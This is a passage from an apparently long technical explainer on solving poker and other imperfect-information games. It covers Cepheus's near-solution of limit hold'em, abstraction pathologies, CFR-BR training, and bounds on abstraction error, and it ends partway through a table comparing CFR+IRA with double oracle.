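Storing the strategy and regrets in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and sorted similar hands next to each other, so that each value was easy to predict from the ones before it. Storing only the prediction errors helped reduce the total to 10.9 terabytes. Rounding too coarsely can stop the strategy from improving, so the team tuned the rounding on smaller games first.

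The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. It split the game into 110,565 parts, and each round took about an hour. The whole run lasted 68.5 days and used 900 years of processor time.

Cepheus's final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. By the same measurement, it wins at least 87.7 mbb/h on average as dealer against any opponent and loses at most 89.7 mbb/h on average in the other seat, so the value of the game to a perfect dealer lies between these two numbers. The gap of about 2 mbb/h is the sum of Cepheus's exploitability in the two seats, so its exploitability in either seat can't be more than that.

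Although the game has been solved, playing other programs against Cepheus cannot certify them. An extended version of the paper (Bowling et al., 2017) reports matches between Cepheus and older programs.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
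| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less than the 2008 version, even though it was much more exploitable. The last two programs did about equally well, but one was almost three times as exploitable as the other.

### A human lifetime of poker

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/h rather than zero. By their standard, a game is essentially solved if a human lifetime of play is not enough to show with 95% confidence that the strategy is imperfect. They imagine someone who plays the best response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes 61,320,000 hands.

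The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. In a one-sided test at the 95% level, an average win has to be 1.64 standard errors above zero to count as evidence that the strategy is imperfect. That is

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or 1.05 mbb/h, which the team rounded down to 1. Cepheus meets this standard, but only just. Over the imagined lifetime, its opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. She would have about a 6% chance of finishing behind and a 46% chance of passing the test. So a lifetime of play could quite easily expose Cepheus, though it could not be relied on to do so.

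By 2017, visitors to the Cepheus website had played a total of 3.6 million hands, about 6% of the imagined lifetime of play, and had lost 170 mbb/h on average.

The standard is less suitable for machine opponents. A program playing the best response would need about 280 million hands to have a 95% chance of passing the test, which would take just over three days at a thousand hands a second. Machines can also play each deal twice with the seats swapped, which cancels some of the luck. Bowling and colleagues did this in the matches against older programs, and their margins of error over two million hands were about 2.6 mbb/h. Without the swap, the margin would have been about 7 mbb/h.

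The standard also depends on how much luck the game involves. In no-limit hold'em, where DeepStack's results imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, a strategy with an exploitability of 5 mbb/h would meet it. Exploitability itself is therefore a more useful measure for someone who expects machine opponents. Cepheus's bound of 0.986 mbb/h stays the same however many hands an opponent plays, although the total the opponent can expect to win keeps growing.

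### The limits of a certificate

A certificate applies to one set of rules, and a small change can invalidate it. In Go, for example, positional superko bans repeating any earlier position. Earlier researchers had solved most small boards under a simpler rule and found that Black can capture everything on a 4 × 7 board, winning by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke showed that under superko, the winning margin with perfect play is only 12 points.

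They also replayed the published line of perfect play under superko. After Black's 25th move, White has a reply that limits Black to a 3-point win. An agent that follows this line is therefore optimal under the old rule but gives up at least 9 points under superko. The difference arises at the very end of the game. Under the old rule, a pass lets Black make an otherwise forbidden capture, but under superko the capture stays illegal and White's group survives.

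The certificate for Cepheus covers only one fixed strategy for two-player limit hold'em with the standard bets. If a developer changed Cepheus to win more from weak players, someone would have to measure the new strategy's exploitability. Takizawa's Othello player would also become a different agent if a tournament clock forced Edax to move before finishing its search.

Finally, the program has to play the certified strategy correctly. The best-response calculation assumes that Cepheus chooses each action with exactly the stored probability. If its random number generator were predictable, an opponent could know when it was bluffing and might win far more than 0.986 mbb/h, even though the stored strategy was correct.

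## How can a finer model of a game give a worse strategy?

Limit hold'em took an enormous computation to solve, and no-limit hold'em is far larger. Many poker developers have instead solved a smaller game that resembles the real one, then used the solution to play the real game. They assumed that a closer resemblance would make the strategy less exploitable. In 2009, Waugh and colleagues found cases where adding detail to the smaller game made the strategy more exploitable.

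### From the real game to a model and back

Abstraction makes a game smaller by merging information sets or removing actions. *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) includes a model of limit hold'em in which the 1,326 possible starting hands form five groups of similar strength, and each group splits into five again whenever new public cards appear. A player must treat all the hands in a group alike. This leaves about 3.6 million information sets, compared with 1.4 × 10¹³ in the real game. In no-limit hold'em, developers also have to remove most of the bet sizes.

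They then solve the small game, usually with CFR, and play the solution in the real game. They can handle cards by looking up which group a hand belongs to, but an opponent can bet an amount that the model doesn't contain, so they have to translate that bet into one it does contain. *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009) describes a rule from a 2007 competition program that compares ratios. Suppose the model contains bets of 4 and 12 chips and the opponent bets 6. The program treats the bet as 4, because 6 is 1.5 times 4 while 12 is twice 6.

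If the pot held 4 chips before the bet and the program calls, the real pot is 16 chips, but the program continues with a strategy for a pot of 12 chips. An opponent can choose bet sizes that widen this gap, which is partly how local best response won so much from Full Cards. A softer rule chooses at random between the two nearest sizes, with probabilities that depend on the ratios. Waugh reports that this usually makes the strategy less exploitable.

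An equilibrium of the small game comes with a guarantee, but only against opponents who stay within that game. A real opponent can distinguish hands that the model merges and make bets that it leaves out. For a strategy σ₁, the two guarantees are

guarantee in the model = min over σ₂ in the model of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

guarantee in the real game = min over all σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

The second minimum covers more opponents, so it can't be higher than the first. It could be much lower, and solving the model more accurately doesn't prevent this.

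A refinement of a model keeps all its distinctions and actions and adds more. It therefore contains every strategy in the coarser model, so its least exploitable strategy is at least as good as the coarser model's. But solving the refined model means finding two strategies that are best responses to each other within it, not finding the least exploitable one. The player's strategy in that pair may do badly against an opponent who isn't restricted to the model.

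### Pathologies in a six-card game

Waugh and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, a public card appears and the players bet again. A player whose card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins.

In their card models, a player with a restricted view learns whether the public card pairs her own. If it doesn't, she isn't told which card it is. Some models also merge the jack and the queen, so that a player knows only whether she holds a king. The table shows how exploitable the first player's strategy is in the real game, in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, which is two chips in this version.

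| First player's view in the model | Opponent has full view | Opponent has restricted view, all ranks separate | Opponent has restricted view, jack and queen merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 491.0 | 348.9 |
| Restricted, all ranks separate | 55.2 | 359.9 | 401.3 |
| Restricted, jack and queen merged | 69.0 | 274.1 | 272.2 |

When the model merges the jack and queen for both players, the resulting strategy is exploitable for 272.2. Separating the two cards for both players is a strict refinement, yet it raises exploitability to 359.9. Waugh and colleagues call this an abstraction pathology. If the opponent's view stays restricted but the first player's view is unrestricted, exploitability rises further, to 491.0. More detail can also help a great deal, since merging all three ranks for both players gives an exploitability of 755.8.

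A small game can have many equilibria, so the solver might have picked a bad one in the finer model. To check, the researchers wrote a linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium of each model. The best equilibrium of the model with separate ranks was still exploitable for 357.7. In other models, the choice of equilibrium mattered much more. When the first player had a full view and the opponent couldn't tell queens from kings, the solver's equilibrium was exploitable for 345.7 and the best one for 232.9. But finding the best equilibrium takes as much work as solving the game with an unrestricted opponent, so it isn't practical for large games.

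The researchers also used a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em with 12 bet sizes to test models that leave out bets. In this game, a millibet is a thousandth of a chip.

| Bets the first player can make in the model | Opponent has the same bets | Opponent has all 12 bets |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
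| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in model raises exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3. Also adding a bet of twice the pot lowers it to 255.4, which is still worse than the all-in model. With all four bet sizes, exploitability falls to 94.0.

The right-hand column shows that even the all-in model contains a strategy exploitable for 5.7, so the first player's lack of bet sizes accounts for very little of the 238.0. Most of it comes from solving the model against an opponent who also lacks them.

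### A pathology worked by hand

Waugh and colleagues also give an example without cards. The row player chooses A or B while the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table shows the row player's payoff.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses B. She receives 7 on average against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. Her guarantee is the lowest of these four numbers. It is highest where the results against c and d are equal:

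8 − 3p = 6p, so p = 8/9 and the guarantee is 16/3 ≈ 5.33

This is the value of the full game. Suppose a developer solves smaller models in which the column player lacks some of his options.

| Column player's options in the model | Row player's equilibrium p | Value in the model | Guarantee in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
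| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

With only a and b, any p of at least 5/8 earns the row player 7. These equilibria include p = 8/9, which is optimal in the full game. The worst of them, p = 5/8, guarantees 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 there. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium, p = 6/11, where 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p. It guarantees only 6 × 6/11 ≈ 3.27 in the full game. The finer model gives a better estimate of the game's value, 6.36 instead of 7, but a worse strategy than any equilibrium of the coarser model.

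The column player can use c to exploit a row player who chooses B too often, and d to exploit one who chooses it too rarely. In a model with c but not d, the row player therefore chooses B less often than she should. The column player can also use b against a row player who chooses B too rarely, but it does much less damage than d.

Giving the row player more options can worsen her strategy even more. Suppose the model lets her play only B and the column player only c. Always playing B guarantees her 5 in the full game. If the model also lets her play A, she always plays A, because it earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. In the full game, the column player answers with d and she gets 0.

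In both cases, the row player's strategy relies on the column player lacking an option in the model that they have in the real game. The same can happen in poker. An opponent in the model who can't tell a jack from a queen must respond to a bet the same way with both. The player can learn to profit from this with bets that would fail against a real opponent, who can fold the jack and call with the queen.

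### Do larger models help in Texas hold'em?

Waugh and colleagues had used ordinary abstraction techniques and hadn't designed Leduc hold'em to produce pathologies, so they expected pathologies to be common in larger poker games too. But two years later, Johanson and colleagues could calculate exact exploitability in limit hold'em, and they found that larger models gave less exploitable strategies with all four abstraction techniques they tried. Two of their comparisons were strict refinements, from 5 groups of hands to 10 and from 6 to 12, and both reduced exploitability slightly. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became less exploitable over four years as their models grew.

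Longer training could make a strategy worse. As CFR ran on a fixed model, exploitability within the model kept falling, but exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. The researchers compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for two models of similar size. With ten groups of hands per round, real exploitability fell to 277 mbb/h after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then eventually rose to 305. With 9,000 groups, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289. A developer who could only measure error within the model would have seen steady progress throughout. Stopping early would have helped, but knowing when to stop requires measuring exploitability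 in the real game.

Another result from 2011 suggests that solving the model exactly is the wrong goal. The Polaris team had changed the payoffs in some of its models to produce more aggressive play. One strategy, from a model that gave winners a 7% bonus, was exploitable for 227 mbb/h in the real game, which has no bonus. The strategy from the unaltered model was exploitable for 235 mbb/h. The researchers suggested that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they had no firm explanation.

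### When refinement cannot hurt

Waugh and colleagues prove that if the model keeps all of the opponent's distinctions and actions from the real game, refining the player's own side never makes her equilibrium strategy more exploitable.

Let S be the set of strategies available to player 1 in the coarser model and S′ the set in the finer one. Every strategy in S is also in S′. Write g(σ₁) for the least that σ₁ can earn against any opponent in the real game. Because the opponent has no restrictions in either model, the minimax theorem implies that player 1's equilibrium strategy in each model is one with the highest available g. Therefore

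g(finer equilibrium) = max over S′ of g ≥ max over S of g = g(coarser equilibrium)

The inequality holds because the maximum over a set can't be lower than the maximum over a subset of it. Exploitability is v₁ − g, so the finer model's strategy is no more exploitable than the coarser one's. The proof assumes that players in the model never forget what they have seen or done, because the minimax theorem can fail if they forget.

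If the model leaves out even one of the opponent's options, the proof no longer works. Solving the model then finds a strategy with the highest guarantee against the remaining opponents, which may not be the strategy with the highest g.

The full-view column of the first Leduc table follows the theorem, falling from 69.0 to 55.2 to 0 as the player's view improves. Waugh and colleagues even solved a model in which the first player doesn't know her own card until the public card appears, and then learns only whether the two form a pair. Solving this model with an unrestricted opponent gave a strategy exploitable for 219.3, less than every result in the table's other two columns.

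### Training against a best response

The theorem suggests that a small model works better if it simplifies only the player's side of the game and leaves the opponent unrestricted. But running CFR this way in limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory for the opponent alone. Johanson, Bard and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm called CFR-BR.

The player still learns by CFR within her model. In the basic version, the opponent plays an exact best response to her current strategy in every round instead of learning. Suppose she earns u per round on average against these responses. She would have averaged at least u against any fixed opponent, since no opponent could have held her to less in any round than the best response did. Her average strategy therefore guarantees at least u in the real game.

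Let g* be the best guarantee of any strategy in her model. A strategy with that guarantee would have earned at least g* per round against the same responses. If her average regret is at most ε, she earned at most ε less per round, so u ≥ g* − ε. As training continues and ε approaches zero, the guarantee of her average strategy approaches g*.

Even with the accelerated method, calculating a full best response in every round of training would take far too long. The researchers therefore split the game in two. In the first two betting rounds, the opponent also learns by CFR. The program then deals four public cards at random, calculates a best response only for the part of the game that follows them, and discards that response afterwards. This version needs about 1.1 gigabytes of memory for the opponent. The average strategy still provably approaches the best in the model, with high probability.

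The table compares the two methods on the same models of limit hold'em, with exploitability in mbb/h.

| Model | CFR for both players | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per round | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups per round | 289 | 61 |
| Model used by Hyperborean 2011 | 104 | 41 |

Changing the opponent helped more than enlarging the model. Hyperborean's model has 5.8 billion information sets, about a hundred times as many as the other two, but CFR-BR found less exploitable strategies in both smaller models than CFR had found in Hyperborean's. Even a model with only two groups per round gave a strategy that would fit on a floppy disk and was exploitable for 218 mbb/h, less than five of the seven 2010 competition programs that Johanson and colleagues had measured.

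The proof doesn't cover every number in the table. In the 9,000-group model and in Hyperborean's model, players forget some earlier information, which the theory doesn't allow. Also, the figure of 41 is for the latest strategy in training, while the average strategy in that run was exploitable for 63. As with Cepheus, an exact best-response calculation makes up for these gaps. That calculation isn't feasible in no-limit hold'em, where computing the best responses that CFR-BR trains against would also be a problem.

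### Worst case against match results

CFR-BR's strategies lose to ordinary CFR strategies from the same model, by around 25 mbb/h with ten groups and 18 mbb/h with 9,000 groups. CFR approaches an equilibrium within the model, so on average no other strategy in the model should beat it. CFR-BR sacrifices some performance against opponents within the model to guard against opponents outside it.

Bard and colleagues studied this trade-off in limit hold'em by varying the two players' models separately. They used 5, 8 or 12 groups of hands for each player, and CFR-BR for the unrestricted opponent. The table gives real exploitability in mbb/h.

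| Groups for the player | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Unrestricted opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 | 283 | 234 | 122 |
| 8 | 380 | 313 | 256 | 101 |
| 12 | 436 | 379 | 289 | 87 |

These were the first pathologies found outside toy poker. With any restricted opponent, giving the player more groups made her strategy more exploitable. The larger sets of groups don't simply subdivide the smaller ones, so they aren't strict refinements, but the pattern is the same as in Leduc hold'em.

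The table also helps explain the encouraging results from 2011, when researchers enlarged both players' models together. Going from 5 groups to 12 for the player alone raises exploitability by 119 mbb/h. Doing the same for the opponent then lowers it by 147, a net improvement of 28. Enlarging both models therefore worked because refining the opponent's model helped more than refining the player's model hurt, but this is not guaranteed in general.

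The strategy with 12 groups for the player and 5 for the opponent was the most exploitable, but it had the best average result against the nine strategies trained with ordinary CFR, winning 19 mbb/h. The least exploitable strategy lost an average of 12 mbb/h against the same nine, and even lost slightly to the one with five groups for each player.

Waugh's thesis suggests why larger models do well in tournaments. Some actions are mistakes against every opponent, and he measured how much a strategy could lose by making them. In Leduc hold'em, strategies that lost less this way tended to do better in tournaments. He argues that solutions to larger models tend to make fewer such mistakes, although he found exceptions. Most competition programs of the time didn't try to exploit their opponents' weaknesses, so avoiding these mistakes could be enough to win.

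### Recent ways to build and judge a model

Judging an abstraction by exploitability requires solving the small game and then computing a best response in the real one. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, propose a way to test algorithms that group poker hands with less computation. For each algorithm, they look for a grouping that makes every distinction the algorithm could make under any settings. They call this grouping the algorithm's resolution bound.

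Several standard algorithms can divide hands only very coarsely. In the last round of limit hold'em, they describe a hand only by how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands it beats, ties with or loses to. They ignore how the hand developed, so a hand that was strong from the start can end up in the same group as one that was weak until the last card. This leaves at most 20,687 groups, compared with 2.4 billion distinct hands after merging equivalent suits. Adding the hand's history to the description raises the number of groups to 639 million.

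Fu and colleagues tested how much history matters in a three-round poker game with a 40-card deck. They solved each model twice, once with an unrestricted opponent and once with both players restricted. In both cases, the strategies that used history were much less exploitable than those that didn't, and nearly matched those from a model that loses no information.

A resolution bound can show that an algorithm discards too much information, but it doesn't put an upper limit on exploitability. The argument that finer groups lead to better play rests on a theorem by Waugh and colleagues, which requires an unrestricted opponent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a finer bound doesn't guarantee better performance. They call pathologies rare, but the results from Leduc and limit hold'em suggest that how rare they are depends on whether researchers refine both players' models together.

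*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a language model to choose the groups. Given the rules of a game, the model generates features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and scores each hand from 0 to 1 on every feature. A standard clustering algorithm then groups hands with similar scores. The method requires no program for evaluating hands and no search of the game tree.

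Li and Huang judged the groups by solving the small game and computing an exact best response in the full one. They tested two no-limit hold'em endgames with one public card to come, released by the developers of Libratus, a program that beat top professionals. With 100 groups, exploitability was up to 62% lower than when they grouped hands by their average chance of winning. In a betting game they invented so that the language model couldn't have read about it, the method also beat a simple ranking of hands.

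This measures what matters, but only in games small enough to compute an exact best response. For four-card Omaha poker and Riichi mahjong, Li and Huang report that the features correspond to strategic ideas that players recognise. Sensible features don't rule out a pathology, because the Leduc models also grouped hands sensibly and still had pathologies. The endgame results leave out the earlier betting, so they don't show how exploitable a program using these groups would be over a whole hand.

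## Can the error from simplifying a game be bounded in advance?

Li and Huang judged a model by solving it and then computing an exact best response in the real game. Nobody can do that second step in no-limit hold'em, so a developer would like a theorem that compares the model with the real game and bounds the exploitability of the model's solution before solving it. Several such theorems exist, and the simplest takes only a few lines to prove. In no-limit hold'em, however, their bounds are larger than the most any player could lose.

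### A bound from payoff errors

Suppose a model has the same moves and information sets as the real game, and its payoffs are wrong by at most δ at every ending. Then for any pair of strategies, player 1's expected payoffs in the two games differ by at most δ, because each ending has the same probability in both.

Write v₁ for the value of the real game and m₁ for the value of the model. An optimal strategy for the model earns at least m₁ there against every opponent, so it earns at least m₁ − δ in the real game. An optimal strategy for the real game earns at least v₁ − δ in the model. No strategy can guarantee more than m₁ in the model, so v₁ ≤ m₁ + δ. The model strategy's exploitability in the real game is therefore

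ε₁ ≤ v₁ − (m₁ − δ) ≤ (m₁ + δ) − (m₁ − δ) = 2δ

If the developer solves the model only approximately, and the strategy guarantees ε′ less than m₁, the limit becomes 2δ + ε′.

No general theorem can give a bound below 2δ. Suppose a player must choose between prizes worth 1 + δ and 1 − δ, and both are worth 1 in the model. Taking the smaller prize is then optimal in the model, but it gives her 2δ less than the larger one. The loss is usually smaller. For example, suppose a model of rock-paper-scissors awards 1.2 points instead of 1 when rock beats scissors. The optimal strategy in the model plays paper 37.5% of the time and the other two moves 31.25% each. With δ = 0.2, the theorem limits its exploitability to 0.4. Its true exploitability is 0.0625, the average amount an opponent wins per game by always playing scissors.

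The bound can also cover actions the model leaves out, if each one resembles an action it keeps. In the matrix game from the previous section, the row player receives 2 or 10 against b, depending on her own choice, and 0 or 6 against d. A model that treats d as b is wrong by up to 4, so the theorem limits exploitability to 8. This limit is uninformative, because even the worst strategy in that game is exploitable for only 5.33. The strategy from the model with a, b and c is exploitable for 2.06. The coarser model with only a and b has less exploitable solutions, but its limit is also 8, so a bound of this kind doesn't rule out abstraction pathologies.

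### Models that lose nothing

If a model merges only strategically equivalent situations, its solution is optimal in the real game. Researchers call this lossless abstraction. Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits is one example.

Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm developed algorithms that find lossless merges in a class of games that includes many forms of poker. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) says that this work made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game that researchers had set as a challenge problem. Its game tree has 3.1 billion nodes.

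Larger games are usually still too large to solve after lossless abstraction. No-limit hold'em, for example, remains far too large even when equivalent suits are merged. Developers therefore have to merge situations that are not equivalent and accept some error.

### Errors in the deal

In 2012, Sandholm and Satinder Singh published the first general bounds for models that lose information. Their results apply to stochastic games, in which the players' actions and chance determine the next state. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, a player can work out a best response one state at a time. Sandholm explains that this doesn't work in poker, where a player has to choose one action for a whole information set. The value of that action depends on the payoff in each situation in the set and on how likely each situation is.

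A model can have the right payoffs but the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model of Leduc hold'em deals each player's card from a separate deck. A player with a king then expects her opponent to hold a king one third of the time, but the real chance is one fifth, because only one of the five remaining cards is a king. The chances of a queen and a jack are also one third each in the model, but two fifths each in the real game. The three absolute errors add up to 4/15, or about 0.27.

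Christian Kroer and Sandholm proved a bound in 2014 that covers both kinds of error in any game with a finite tree, provided that players in the model never forget anything. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, give a slightly sharper version. First add a constant to all payoffs so that none is negative, and let W be the highest. If both players use the model's equilibrium in the real game, neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy, where

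ε = max over players i of [2Rᵢ + W × Cᵢ] + 2W × C₀

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability averaged over the two seats is then at most ε.

A computer can calculate R, the payoff error, by working back from the ends of the tree. At each end, it takes the difference between the real payoff and the model's. At a chance move it averages the errors below, and at a player's move it takes the largest. C₀ adds up the errors in chance probabilities over every level where chance moves. Cᵢ adds up the resulting errors in player i's beliefs over every level where she moves. If the chance probabilities are all correct, only 2R remains, as in the simple proof.

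In the Leduc model with separate decks, the deal contributes 2 × 0.27W, where W is the gap between the best and worst possible results, and the first player's opening decision contributes another 0.27W. The limit is therefore at least 0.8W before counting any later decisions. The theorem makes this limit larger than necessary, because when probabilities change by a total of 0.27, an average of numbers between 0 and W can change by at most half of 0.27W.

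Calculating the bound doesn't require solving either game, but it does require comparing their trees, which is impractical for a game the size of no-limit hold'em unless the same structure repeats throughout. Finding the model of a given size with the lowest bound is harder still. Kroer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Earlier algorithms simplified the problem by choosing merges one level of the tree at a time. According to Sandholm, the 2014 paper proves that this can miss even obvious lossless merges.

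### When the model makes a player forget

Many poker models make players forget details of earlier rounds, which leaves room for finer distinctions between current hands. However, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard if players can forget. CFR still runs on such a model, but the usual proof that it approaches an optimal strategy no longer applies.

In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), Marc Lanctot and colleagues studied which details a player can safely forget. Suppose two players each roll a die in secret, bet, roll again and bet again, and the higher total wins. After the second roll, a player with a 2 and a 5 can forget which came first, because the order doesn't affect her chances from then on. Lanctot and colleagues call a game well-formed if players forget only details that are irrelevant in this sense, and they proved that CFR's average regret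 still approaches zero in these games.

They then defined skew well-formed games, in which the payoffs in merged situations may deviate from proportionality by up to a constant. In one of their examples, that constant is a fixed fraction of the largest pot the players can still reach. CFR's regret may never disappear in such a game, but the theorem limits how much remains.

Payoffs need only be proportional because multiplying every payoff in a situation by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. A player can use the same strategy for a pot of 10 chips and a pot of 20 if everything else scales with the pot.

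Lanctot and colleagues' bound grows with the number of information sets. In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), which appeared at a conference in 2016, Kroer and Sandholm gave a bound that grows with the height of the tree instead and also allows errors in chance probabilities. Their bound for models without forgetting depends on neither the number of information sets nor the height. Suppose every merge causes a payoff error of 0.001 big blinds in a game with 20 levels and as many information sets as limit hold'em. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 10¹⁰ big blinds if it grows with the number of information sets and 0.02 if it grows with the height. For a model without forgetting, it is 0.002.

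### What the 2018 framework relaxed

When two situations are merged, all these theorems for games with hidden information pair each ending reachable from one with an ending reachable from the other. The paired endings must have similar payoffs and chance probabilities, and the players must have passed through the same information sets in the model and taken the same actions on the way to both. The best practical algorithms for grouping poker hands don't satisfy this last condition.

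In 2018, Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, removed it. They compare the games in two steps. The first step compares the real game with a version of the model in which nobody forgets anything, and the second compares that version with the model itself. In simplified notation, the most that player i can gain by changing strategy in the real game is

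εᵢ = ε′ + M(σ*) − M(σ) + Σ π*(I) × F(I)

Here ε′ is the most a player could gain in the model, σ is the strategy taken from the model, and σ* is a best response in the real game. M is the difference in average payoff from the first step, and it depends on the strategy used. F(I) is the error from merging at information set I, and π*(I) is the probability that play reaches I when player i uses the best response. The theorem assumes that the model's information sets can be listed in a single order such that no line of play moves to an earlier set or returns to the same one.

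Because the formula subtracts M(σ) from M(σ*), errors that affect both strategies equally cancel out. If the model overstates every payoff to a player by one chip, the simple theorem bounds her loss at two chips, but the exact formula correctly gives zero. The formula is also the first to cover approximate equilibria of the model, which are usually all that a developer can compute.

The formula shows where the error comes from, but evaluating it requires a best response in the real game, which is the calculation the developer wanted to avoid. To get a bound in advance, Kroer and Sandholm assume that errors in the probability of reaching a situation come only from chance. They can then replace the best response with a worst case over all the player's strategies. The result recovers the earlier bounds and is often tighter, because it averages some errors where the earlier proofs took the largest.

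One of their examples shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Chance picks one of four situations with equal probability, and player 1 sees which. She can stop or continue. If she continues, player 2 guesses left or right, winning one point if he is correct and losing one if he is wrong. In the stopping payoffs below, 0.02 stands for a number that can be arbitrarily small.

| Situation | Correct guess | Player 2 receives if player 1 stops | Player 1's choice in the model |
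|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.02 | Stop |
| 2 | Left | +0.02 | Continue |
| 3 | Right | +0.02 | Continue |
| 4 | Left | −0.02 | Stop |

In the real game, player 2 knows whether he is in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. The model merges these two cases, so he can't tell them apart. This causes an error even though each guess earns the same in situation 1 as in situation 3, and the same in 2 as in 4. In the model's equilibrium, he guesses at random and averages −0.01. In the real game, he can work out that player 1 continues only in situations 2 and 3, so he always guesses correctly and averages 0.49.

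The payoff error is zero, but player 2 gains half a point. The model is wrong about how likely player 2 is to be in each situation. Those probabilities depend on player 1's strategy, so comparing payoffs and chance probabilities cannot detect the error.

### Choosing a few points from a range

Some games let a player choose any amount within a range, such as a bid in an auction or the power of a radio signal. Kroer and Sandholm's 2015 paper bounds the error from keeping only a few of these amounts. The main condition is that the rest of the game has the same shape whatever amount the player chooses.

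Suppose the range has length D, and changing the amount by one unit changes any payoff by at most L. If a model keeps k evenly spaced points, each in the middle of its own segment, no real action is more than D/(2k) from a point in the model. The payoff error is therefore at most LD/(2k), and if there are no chance errors, the bound is

2 × LD/(2k) = LD/k

For example, with a range from 0 to 100 and L = 0.01, ten points at 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 give a bound of 0.1. Doubling the number of points halves the bound. Kroer and Sandholm prove that even spacing gives the lowest bound when L is all that is known about the payoffs. If the errors follow more complicated curves, finding the best points can be NP-hard, although efficient methods exist when the total error is a convex function of the points chosen.

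Poker developers don't space bets evenly in no-limit hold'em, though it looks like a natural place to do so. One program used bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, plus all-in, which is about 133 times the pot at the start of a hand. Kroer and Sandholm suggest that even spacing may not be best here because bets violate their condition. A large bet leaves fewer chips for later raises, so the rest of the game has a different shape than it would after a smaller bet. A developer could add dummy actions to make the shapes match, but Kroer and Sandholm say it is unclear how this would affect the bound.

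A program also needs a rule for translating bets that fall between the sizes in its model. Sandholm reports that most leading teams had adopted a rule he developed with Sam Ganzfried. If the model contains bets of A and B, the program treats a bet of x between them as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

and otherwise as B, with all sizes measured in pots. A bet of 67 pots is halfway between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet of 133 pots. The rule treats it as pot-sized only 1.5% of the time, while a rule based on plain distance would do so half the time. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule was less exploitable than earlier ones in three small games, but it comes with no bound for large ones. Sandholm wrote in 2015 that translation tended to leave even the best no-limit programs highly exploitable through clever bet sizing.

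### Adding detail back where it matters

A developer can also start with a crude model and improve it while solving it. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) presents one such algorithm, CFR+IRA. It runs CFR+ on a model that makes players forget a great deal and tracks the regret at a small random sample of the real game's information sets. If regret at one of them falls more slowly than CFR+ guarantees in the real game, the algorithm separates that information set from its group.

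A second, faster test splits a group when its members currently favour different actions, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose two situations have been merged. Half the time, action c is better than d by 10 points in the first situation and by 1 point in the second. The other half, c is worse than d by 1 point in the first and by 10 points in the second. Both situations always favour the same action at the same time, so the test never separates them, and the player ends up choosing at random and averaging 2.75 points. If she could tell them apart, she would always play c in the first and d in the second, and average 5.

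Čermák and colleagues tested the algorithm on poker with a 12-card deck, a version of Goofspiel, and a pursuit game in which two units try to catch an attacker on a graph. The table shows how much of each game the model had to contain before the two players' exploitabilities added up to 0.05. The double oracle algorithm, used for comparison, starts with a few actions and adds best responses.

| Game | Information sets | CFR+IRA | Double oracle |
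|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, smaller version | About 10,000 | 14.9% | 47.8% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | About 10,000 | 3.1% | 17.2% |
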